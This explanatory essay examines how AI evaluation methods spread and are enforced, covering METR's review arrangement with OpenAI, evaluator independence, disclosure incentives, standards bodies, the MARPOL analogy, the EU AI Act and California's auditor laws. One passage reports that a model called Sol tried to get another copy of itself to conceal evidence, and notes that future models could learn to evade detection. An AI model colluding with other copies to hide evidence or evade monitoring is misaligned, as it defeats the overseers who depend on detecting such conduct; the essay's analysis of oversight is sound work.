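METR's agreement with OpenAI required the company's communications and legal teams to review and approve the report containing this disclosure. METR understood informally that the reviewers would check only for confidential material, and it says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to treat the report as robust oversight. METR had accepted the same condition for its report on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

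### Parts that hold by themselves and parts that are costly

These cases suggest that an evaluation method can be self-enforcing in some parts and not in others.

| Part of the method | What a party gains by doing less | Whether outsiders can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Log formats, terms, visible procedures | Little, since others can no longer read or reuse its results | Usually |
| Elicitation effort | Lower costs, and lower scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Rarely |
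| Disclosure | Fewer unflattering results in public | Only if someone else has the results |
| Independence of evaluators | More control over the findings | Only if the contract terms are public |

Elicitation is the hardest of these to judge because a developer's incentive to seek a higher score depends on the test. OpenAI investigated Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 and raised it from 13.3% to 38.3%. A high score on that benchmark is good publicity. If the benchmark had instead measured a dangerous ability, with extra safeguards required above 25%, the higher score would have triggered them, and a developer would have had much less reason to investigate. Both setups could have produced complete logs in the same format.

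Published research offers some evidence of this division. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended. Nine discussed their limitations, which takes a few paragraphs. Only one met his test for transparency, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but independent checking is unlikely to be common, since the 95% interval for the share of papers citing such a check has an upper limit of about 28%.

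Independence was the subject of an open letter in September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Several AI companies had just called for outside evaluators to work inside their offices, and more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what would make this credible:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and receive no payment that depends on their findings.
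- Each company takes in several evaluation organisations and lets them say where they disagree.
- They can publish their findings and the terms of their access, after a time-limited redaction process that covers only matters such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
- Companies cannot retaliate against them, and their funding survives an unflattering report.
- They get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff.

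OpenAI's right to approve METR's report would not meet the condition on publishing if it extended beyond those redactions. Many of the signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from better access and funding, but that does not make the conditions unreasonable. The greater difficulty is that evaluators compete, so if one refuses to give a company the right of approval, the company can invite another that accepts it.

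Independent evaluators also need an incentive to test thoroughly. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators. Thorough testing is expensive, and companies see how thorough a regulator is before they decide how safely to behave. Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch works badly, because a thorough regulator makes companies behave safely and so catches none and cannot recover its costs. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have found. Somebody else must discover what they missed, so the model still requires a government that watches the market closely.

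### Whether candour pays

Navaie argues that a laboratory adopting stricter norms alone is at a disadvantage. It pays for documentation, disclosure and hostile attempts to refute its claims, while competitors that skip this work can move faster and gain an edge in funding, hiring and sales. He suggests that conferences could refuse safety papers without independent checks, funders could reserve 5 to 10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute important claims, and regulators could build the norms into existing rules. Even then, he expects a laboratory that competes purely on capability to remain at some disadvantage.

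Navaie calls this a coordination problem, which is right only if a laboratory would keep to the norms once all its competitors had adopted them. If it could still gain by quietly cutting its own checks, the problem is a prisoner's dilemma, and a simultaneous start would not solve it. His point about speed suggests that it is a prisoner's dilemma.

The reply is that developers release many models, and people remember who misled them. Suppose a developer gets a benefit of 2 from each release if it reports candidly and 3 if it hides a bad result, and after each release there is an 80% chance of another. A candid developer can expect 10 in total. If customers who discover a concealment never trust the developer again, so that it gets 0 from then on, it does better by being candid as long as the chance of discovery is more than one in eight per release. If it gets 0 for only one release before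 customers forgive it, the chance has to be more than five in eight. The reply therefore holds only if checks are likely enough to discover concealment and customers remember it for long enough.

Evaluators sometimes reward candour. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol had misbehaved inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents. It added that it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they could have learned to evade detection. A developer that reported nothing would not have earned the same confidence from METR. It is less clear that customers reward candour, since the 99.9% figure for Astra spread widely without the footnote.

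Repeated testing could raise the chance of discovery. Navaie proposes that an independent team try to reproduce a fixed share of important safety claims, chosen by lottery so that laboratories cannot steer the checks away from their weakest results. In the example where customers never forgive, checking slightly more than one release in eight would be enough if every check found what the developer had hidden. If checks found it only half the time, the lottery would have to cover more than one release in four.

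## What law, procurement and trade rules add

Someone has to order and pay for random checks of safety claims, such as those Navaie proposes. Governments can do this by law. They can also influence evaluation methods through what they buy and the trade rules they agree to. How much these measures add depends on how far companies would converge on the same methods without them.

### The case that markets suffice

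In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a common machine-readable record to accompany every AI system, listing the system's intended use, test results, training data sources and energy use. Each country could apply its own limits to the same record. Wasi and colleagues expect the format to spread without a treaty, because a company that sells in many countries would rather prepare one record than many.

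Suppose each country's own paperwork costs a company 3, while a common record costs 5 to prepare and 1 to adapt for each country. A company that sells in five countries would spend 15 on separate paperwork and 10 on the common record, so it adopts the common record. A company that sells in only two would spend 6 on separate paperwork and 7 on the common record, so it keeps the separate paperwork.

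The saving exists only because the countries demand paperwork. If none did, the company could spend nothing on it. The argument therefore explains why companies would agree on a format for something they already have to do, but not why they would do it if it weren't required.

Wasi and colleagues' plan starts with large public buyers, such as the US Department of Defense, refusing to buy AI software without the record. Cloud providers would agree on the format within about three years, and ISO might ratify it after four or five. Their closest precedent is the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, which spread because of a US executive order and the purchasing rules that followed. They describe this as adoption through procurement rather than law, but the two may differ little for a company that depends on government contracts.

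Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, made an earlier and more cautious case for voluntary standards. He thinks compatibility standards, such as Wi-Fi, need no enforcement once people have agreed on them, but standards that impose costs for other people's benefit do need it. ISO 14001, an environmental management standard of the second kind, had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, although certifying a single facility can cost more than $100,000. Firms pay for certification partly to improve their reputation with environmental regulators. Governments also write "nominally voluntary" standards into regulations and contracts, and large companies demand them from suppliers. Cihon did not expect market forces to spread standards for basic AI research, which is far removed from any sale.

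More recent evidence supports his caution. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, who said that few organisations had adopted international AI standards. An exception was ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI. This is expert opinion, because there are no public data on who uses which standard. In some industries, a dominant buyer can make its suppliers get certified, but general-purpose AI has so many kinds of customer that few buyers have this power.

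Roberts and Ziosi also point out that AI companies' systems, unlike railway tracks, rarely have to work together. This weakens the case for self-enforcing standards for AI systems in general, but less so for evaluation, where people need to read and compare each other's results.

### How the tanker rules spread

In *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (2016), Columbia University economist Scott Barrett argues that countries struggle to cooperate voluntarily or to enforce agreements, but coordinate relatively easily. A treaty may therefore work better if its designers can change countries' incentives, turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

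His example is MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, which dates from 1973 and 1978. Tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater to stay stable, then pump the oily water into the sea. Earlier rules limited these discharges, but it was hard to catch a ship breaking them in the open ocean. MARPOL kept limits on discharges and also required many new tankers to have separate tanks for the seawater, which an inspector can check for in port.

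Suppose a tanker earns 1 unit a year from trade with each of ten countries, and separate tanks cost its owner 4 units a year. An owner who fits the tanks earns 6 units a year, while one who doesn't earns 10 minus 1 for each country that bans tankers without them. Fitting the tanks is more profitable once five countries have a ban. By then a country also loses little by imposing a ban, because most owners have a reason to comply.

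A ban by only three countries would fail, because owners could keep their old ships and earn 7 elsewhere. The three countries would also have to pay more for their oil. MARPOL protected countries from this by not taking effect until at least 15 states had joined, with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage between them. A country could therefore join early without having to close its ports almost alone.

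MARPOL still depended on port inspectors to check ships and detain or turn away those that broke the rules. These penalties were easy to apply, and inspectors could see the tanks, but discharges at sea remained a problem. According to an OECD paper, most shipowners try to comply with environmental rules, but one study estimated that illegal routine discharges released over eight times as much oil every year as the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill.

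### Whether AI evaluation could tip in the same way

| Condition | Tanker design | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Governments can withhold something valuable | Entry to ports | Access to a large market, public contracts |
| Each country that joins adds to the pressure | Yes, because a ship needs access to many ports | Partly, because developers can treat countries differently |
| Outsiders can check compliance | Easily for tanks, rarely for discharges | Easily for shared logs, rarely for effort |
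| The agreement waits for a minimum number | Yes | Not in the Network's guide or California's laws |
| The choice is hard to reverse | Yes, because ships last for decades | Only partly, because settings can change with each model |

Market access is the closest equivalent to port access. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. Cihon notes that a multinational may find it cheaper to follow one large market's rules everywhere, and may then lobby other governments to impose the same rules on its competitors. DuPont did this after the US regulated chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

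However, a tanker's owner cannot change its tanks between ports, whereas a developer can write a report for European regulators and withhold it elsewhere. It can also release a model later in Europe, or not at all. Once a developer has paid for a test, though, sharing the result with another government costs almost nothing, so the main reason to withhold it would be that it is unflattering.

Evaluation agreements could, like MARPOL, take effect only once a minimum number of parties have joined. Developers might promise outside evaluators a month with each new model, with the promise binding nobody until all the leading companies have made it. A developer could then sign without fear of being the only one to wait. But after the promise took effect, each developer would still gain by cutting the month short.

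In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) identifies the same problem in climate policy, where a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. He warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility. An EU threat to exclude a leading American model could raise similar doubts, because European customers would lose the model too. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) find that linking such a problem to trade produces a coordination game at best. Even a link that could work may therefore fail if countries do not expect each other to use it.

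### A rule as a temporary push

Suppose a law requires some of the ten evaluators in the earlier example to use the new method. In that example, each fellow user adds 1 to a method's value, and the old method is worth 3 more than the new one before counting users. The new method's critical mass was seven.

| Evaluators the law covers | What the others do | What happens after repeal |
|---|---|---|
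| 6 | Stay, since each gets 6 either way | The six go back, since each gets 5 by staying and 7 by returning |
| 7 | Join, since each gets 7 instead of 5 | All ten stay, since each gets 9 by staying and 3 by leaving alone |

A law that covers six evaluators changes what they do only while it is in force. If it covers seven, the effect can be permanent, as long as the law lasts until the others have joined. If the government repeals it when exactly seven are using the new method, each gets 6 whether it keeps that method or returns to the old one, so the new method may or may not last.

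In this example, the law moved everyone to the worse method, so a method's survival after repeal is not evidence that the government chose well.

The new method would not survive if evaluators gained little from sharing it. If each fellow user is worth only 0.25, an evaluator gets 2.25 by staying with the other nine and 3 by returning to the old method alone. The new method might also fail if evaluators expect everyone to go back, since each then does better by going back too. A repeal date set well in advance makes a joint return easier because everyone knows when to move.

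Parts of the method that take a lot of work and are hard to see are also likely to disappear. Suppose thorough elicitation reduces each evaluator's payoff by 2 a year. After repeal, an evaluator that keeps the method and does this work gets 7, and one that openly returns to the old method gets 3. An evaluator that skips the work but keeps the method's name gets 9, as long as its readers believe it. The name could therefore stay in use for years after evaluators stop doing the work that the law was meant to spread.

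A benchmark's short life also limits the law's effect. When evaluators need a replacement, they have to coordinate again, possibly without the law's help. A law that moved them to a common log format could have a longer effect because they can keep the format when the tasks change.

Evaluators outside a law's reach also need to believe that the law will last before they change their methods to match it. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) describes how Australia proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024, then set them aside in December 2025 in favour of existing law. Less than a year later, the government announced that it would require independent evaluation of frontier models. An evaluator elsewhere would have had good reason to wait before adopting Australia's methods.

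### What the present measures require

The EU has the strongest legal measures. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, which requires valid and reproducible evaluations but does not specify a benchmark or harness. The maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

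For the Act's high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, the EU has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write detailed "harmonised standards". Regulators will presume that a company following these standards complies with the parts of the Act that the standards cover. A company can use another method, but it must then show that the method is good enough. The standards will therefore attract users even though they are voluntary. A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

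European standards may still differ from international ones. Roberts and Ziosi report that CEN and CENELEC will adopt some ISO/IEC standards directly, but that others were inadequate for the Act. The European Commission also wants some control over the text. Hennessy and Mügge found in *European standardization in flux* that the Commission had taken part in working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights, in ways it admitted were exceptional.

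World Trade Organization (WTO) rules put weaker pressure on countries to use international standards. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members should base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. If ISO published a standard for AI testing based on NIST's draft, a country that wrote different rules might have to justify them.

But a country can depart from a standard that is ineffective or inappropriate for its aims, and can act quickly on urgent problems of safety or national security. The agreement does not oblige anyone to regulate, and Cihon notes that scholars disagree about whether it covers digital products without a physical form. He counted about 25,000 notices of national measures and 473 formal concerns as of 2015, but only six disputes.

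California has started by regulating AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register. Auditors must file a standard procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those from ISO and NIST, and may not evaluate their own earlier work. SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations".

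Neither law requires developers to have an audit, but an audit can help reduce their liability for harm. Like the EU's presumption, this benefits companies that take an approved route but doesn't require them to take it. The laws also give auditors a reason to follow ISO and NIST, without specifying which test to run.

Nine days later, Newsom ordered agencies to meet some of the deadlines about a year early. He also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether California should set standards for an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Such standards could affect methods more than either law does. Without them, an auditor could be independent and registered but still run a weak test. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember behind AB 1405, sees a possible conflict of interest in evaluators'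 contracts with the companies they evaluate.

At the national level, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Two companies could comply with it and still publish results that can't be compared. So far, governments have pushed companies more to undergo and document tests than to use any particular method.

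### How law can keep a method in place

Lock-in normally ends if everyone agrees to switch together, but if a law names the method, they also have to wait for the law to change. In the earlier example, ten users wore out a test in six months. If amending the law took two years, they would have to keep running a worthless test for another 18 months.

This could easily have happened with SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended only from February to July 2026. If a legislature had followed that advice in April, by the summer it would have been requiring companies to use a faulty test.

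Governments can leave the details to a standards body. Hennessy and Mügge note that legislators like this because a standard is easier to update than a statute. But ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop. The first version of METR's time horizon lasted ten months, so even 18 months would have been too slow for it.

Thresholds in law can also become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year. After three years, developers could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computation, or 1.25 × 10^24 operations, and the presumption would not apply to the new model. The Act allows the Commission to respond by changing the threshold or by designating individual models trained with less computation.

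Even when officials can change a rule quickly, they may face opposition. Auditors will have written procedures around the old method and companies will have paid for certificates based on it, so both have a reason to defend it. So do companies that expect to do worse under its replacement.

### Whether to standardise early

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should not try to standardise the frontier of AI. They distinguish "leading-edge" problems, where the technology and the best tests are still changing, from well-established "trailing-edge" ones. Under their proposal, ISO would write general rules for processes and management, while government institutes and industry groups would write the detailed tests. Roberts and Ziosi want these organisations to work together more closely because the links between standards bodies and the institutes appear to be weak.

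Speed is only part of their argument. One of their interviewees estimated that newcomers need more than 18 months to become comfortable in the standards process. Others described new members reopening questions that the group had nearly settled. OpenAI and several other leading developers were largely absent. ISO has faster procedures, but they allow less scrutiny and are still slow compared with AI development.

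Roberts and Ziosi's case study was fairness in language models, where people disagree about values as well as measurement. For example, one interviewee said that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to use in the UK. Standards bodies might agree more easily on a test of hacking ability. But such a test could become obsolete sooner than a definition of fairness, so Roberts and Ziosi's conclusion probably still holds for benchmarks.

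Cihon argues for starting work on AI standards early because he expects them to become more contentious, as telecommunications standards did. He also thinks that early agreement on definitions and measurements can prepare the way for stronger commitments, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer provided the framework for the later Montreal Protocol. Arthur's model gives another reason to act early, since people's choices are easiest to change before one method has a large lead.

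Early definitions can become outdated too. ISO and IEC published a standard for AI terminology in 2022 and are updating it for advanced systems. Many standards on bias are also written for systems that sort people or objects into categories, so they fit poorly when a model writes free text. Still, people can often revise a definition without rerunning any models.

The two positions are compatible if governments settle terminology, record formats and disclosure rules early and leave task sets to faster organisations. For example, a common term for elicitation would be useful even if evaluators used different prompts.

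### Keeping rules up to date

A law can prevent confusion by citing a dated version of a method. Companies then know what they have to do, and a private body cannot change their legal duties by rewriting its standard. But the cited version can become obsolete. Citing the latest version keeps the law current but gives the standards body more power. Wasi and colleagues suggest a stable core with major revisions every few years, plus modules that experts can update more often. They acknowledge that frequent updates could exhaust the companies that must follow them.

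Review dates make governments reconsider a method even if nobody complains. They work best if the requirement to use the method lapses unless governments renew it. But if the period is too short, evaluators may not recover the cost of changing methods. In the earlier example, the ten institutes that moved together took 16 months to recover that cost, so a one-year guarantee would have been too short.

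A law can require an evaluation to have certain properties instead of naming a method. It could require evaluators to test on questions the model has not trained on, show that the test can distinguish the best models, and report the uncertainty in their results. Yoo cites similar advice from Australia's Productivity Commission, which wants governments to regulate outcomes where possible because rules for specific technologies can quickly become outdated.

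Requiring a test to have certain properties, rather than naming the test, is the best protection against a worn-out benchmark, but it does little to get evaluators to use the same method. Seven evaluators could meet the requirements with seven different methods, leaving no common method for others to adopt. Developers could also pick whichever acceptable test gives them the best result. Someone would have to judge whether each test has the required properties, which takes more skill than checking its name against a list.

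Running the old and new methods on the same models helps regulators convert a threshold from one to the other. For example, a threshold of 180 minutes on the old version of METR's time horizon falls between the values for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Interpolating between the two models' new values gives roughly 240 minutes on the new version. Results from two models, with wide margins of error, are not enough to set a legal limit, but results from ten or twenty would give regulators a much better basis.

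When the old and new methods run in parallel until a fixed date, everyone also knows when the others will move, so nobody has to go first. But evaluators have to pay for both methods, and they need to start while the old one can still distinguish the best models, because after that, comparing results gives little information about where an old threshold belongs on the new scale.

These remedies work better together. A law could require the properties of a good test, while a regulator keeps a list of dated methods that it presumes have them. The EU's harmonised standards already use a presumption of this kind. The list would give evaluators a common method, and other methods would remain legal. The regulator would remove a method only after a parallel run with its replacement. Small evaluators would probably stick to the list, because proving that another method is good enough costs money.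 The regulator would therefore need staff who can tell when a listed test has stopped working, and the authority to remove it within months.
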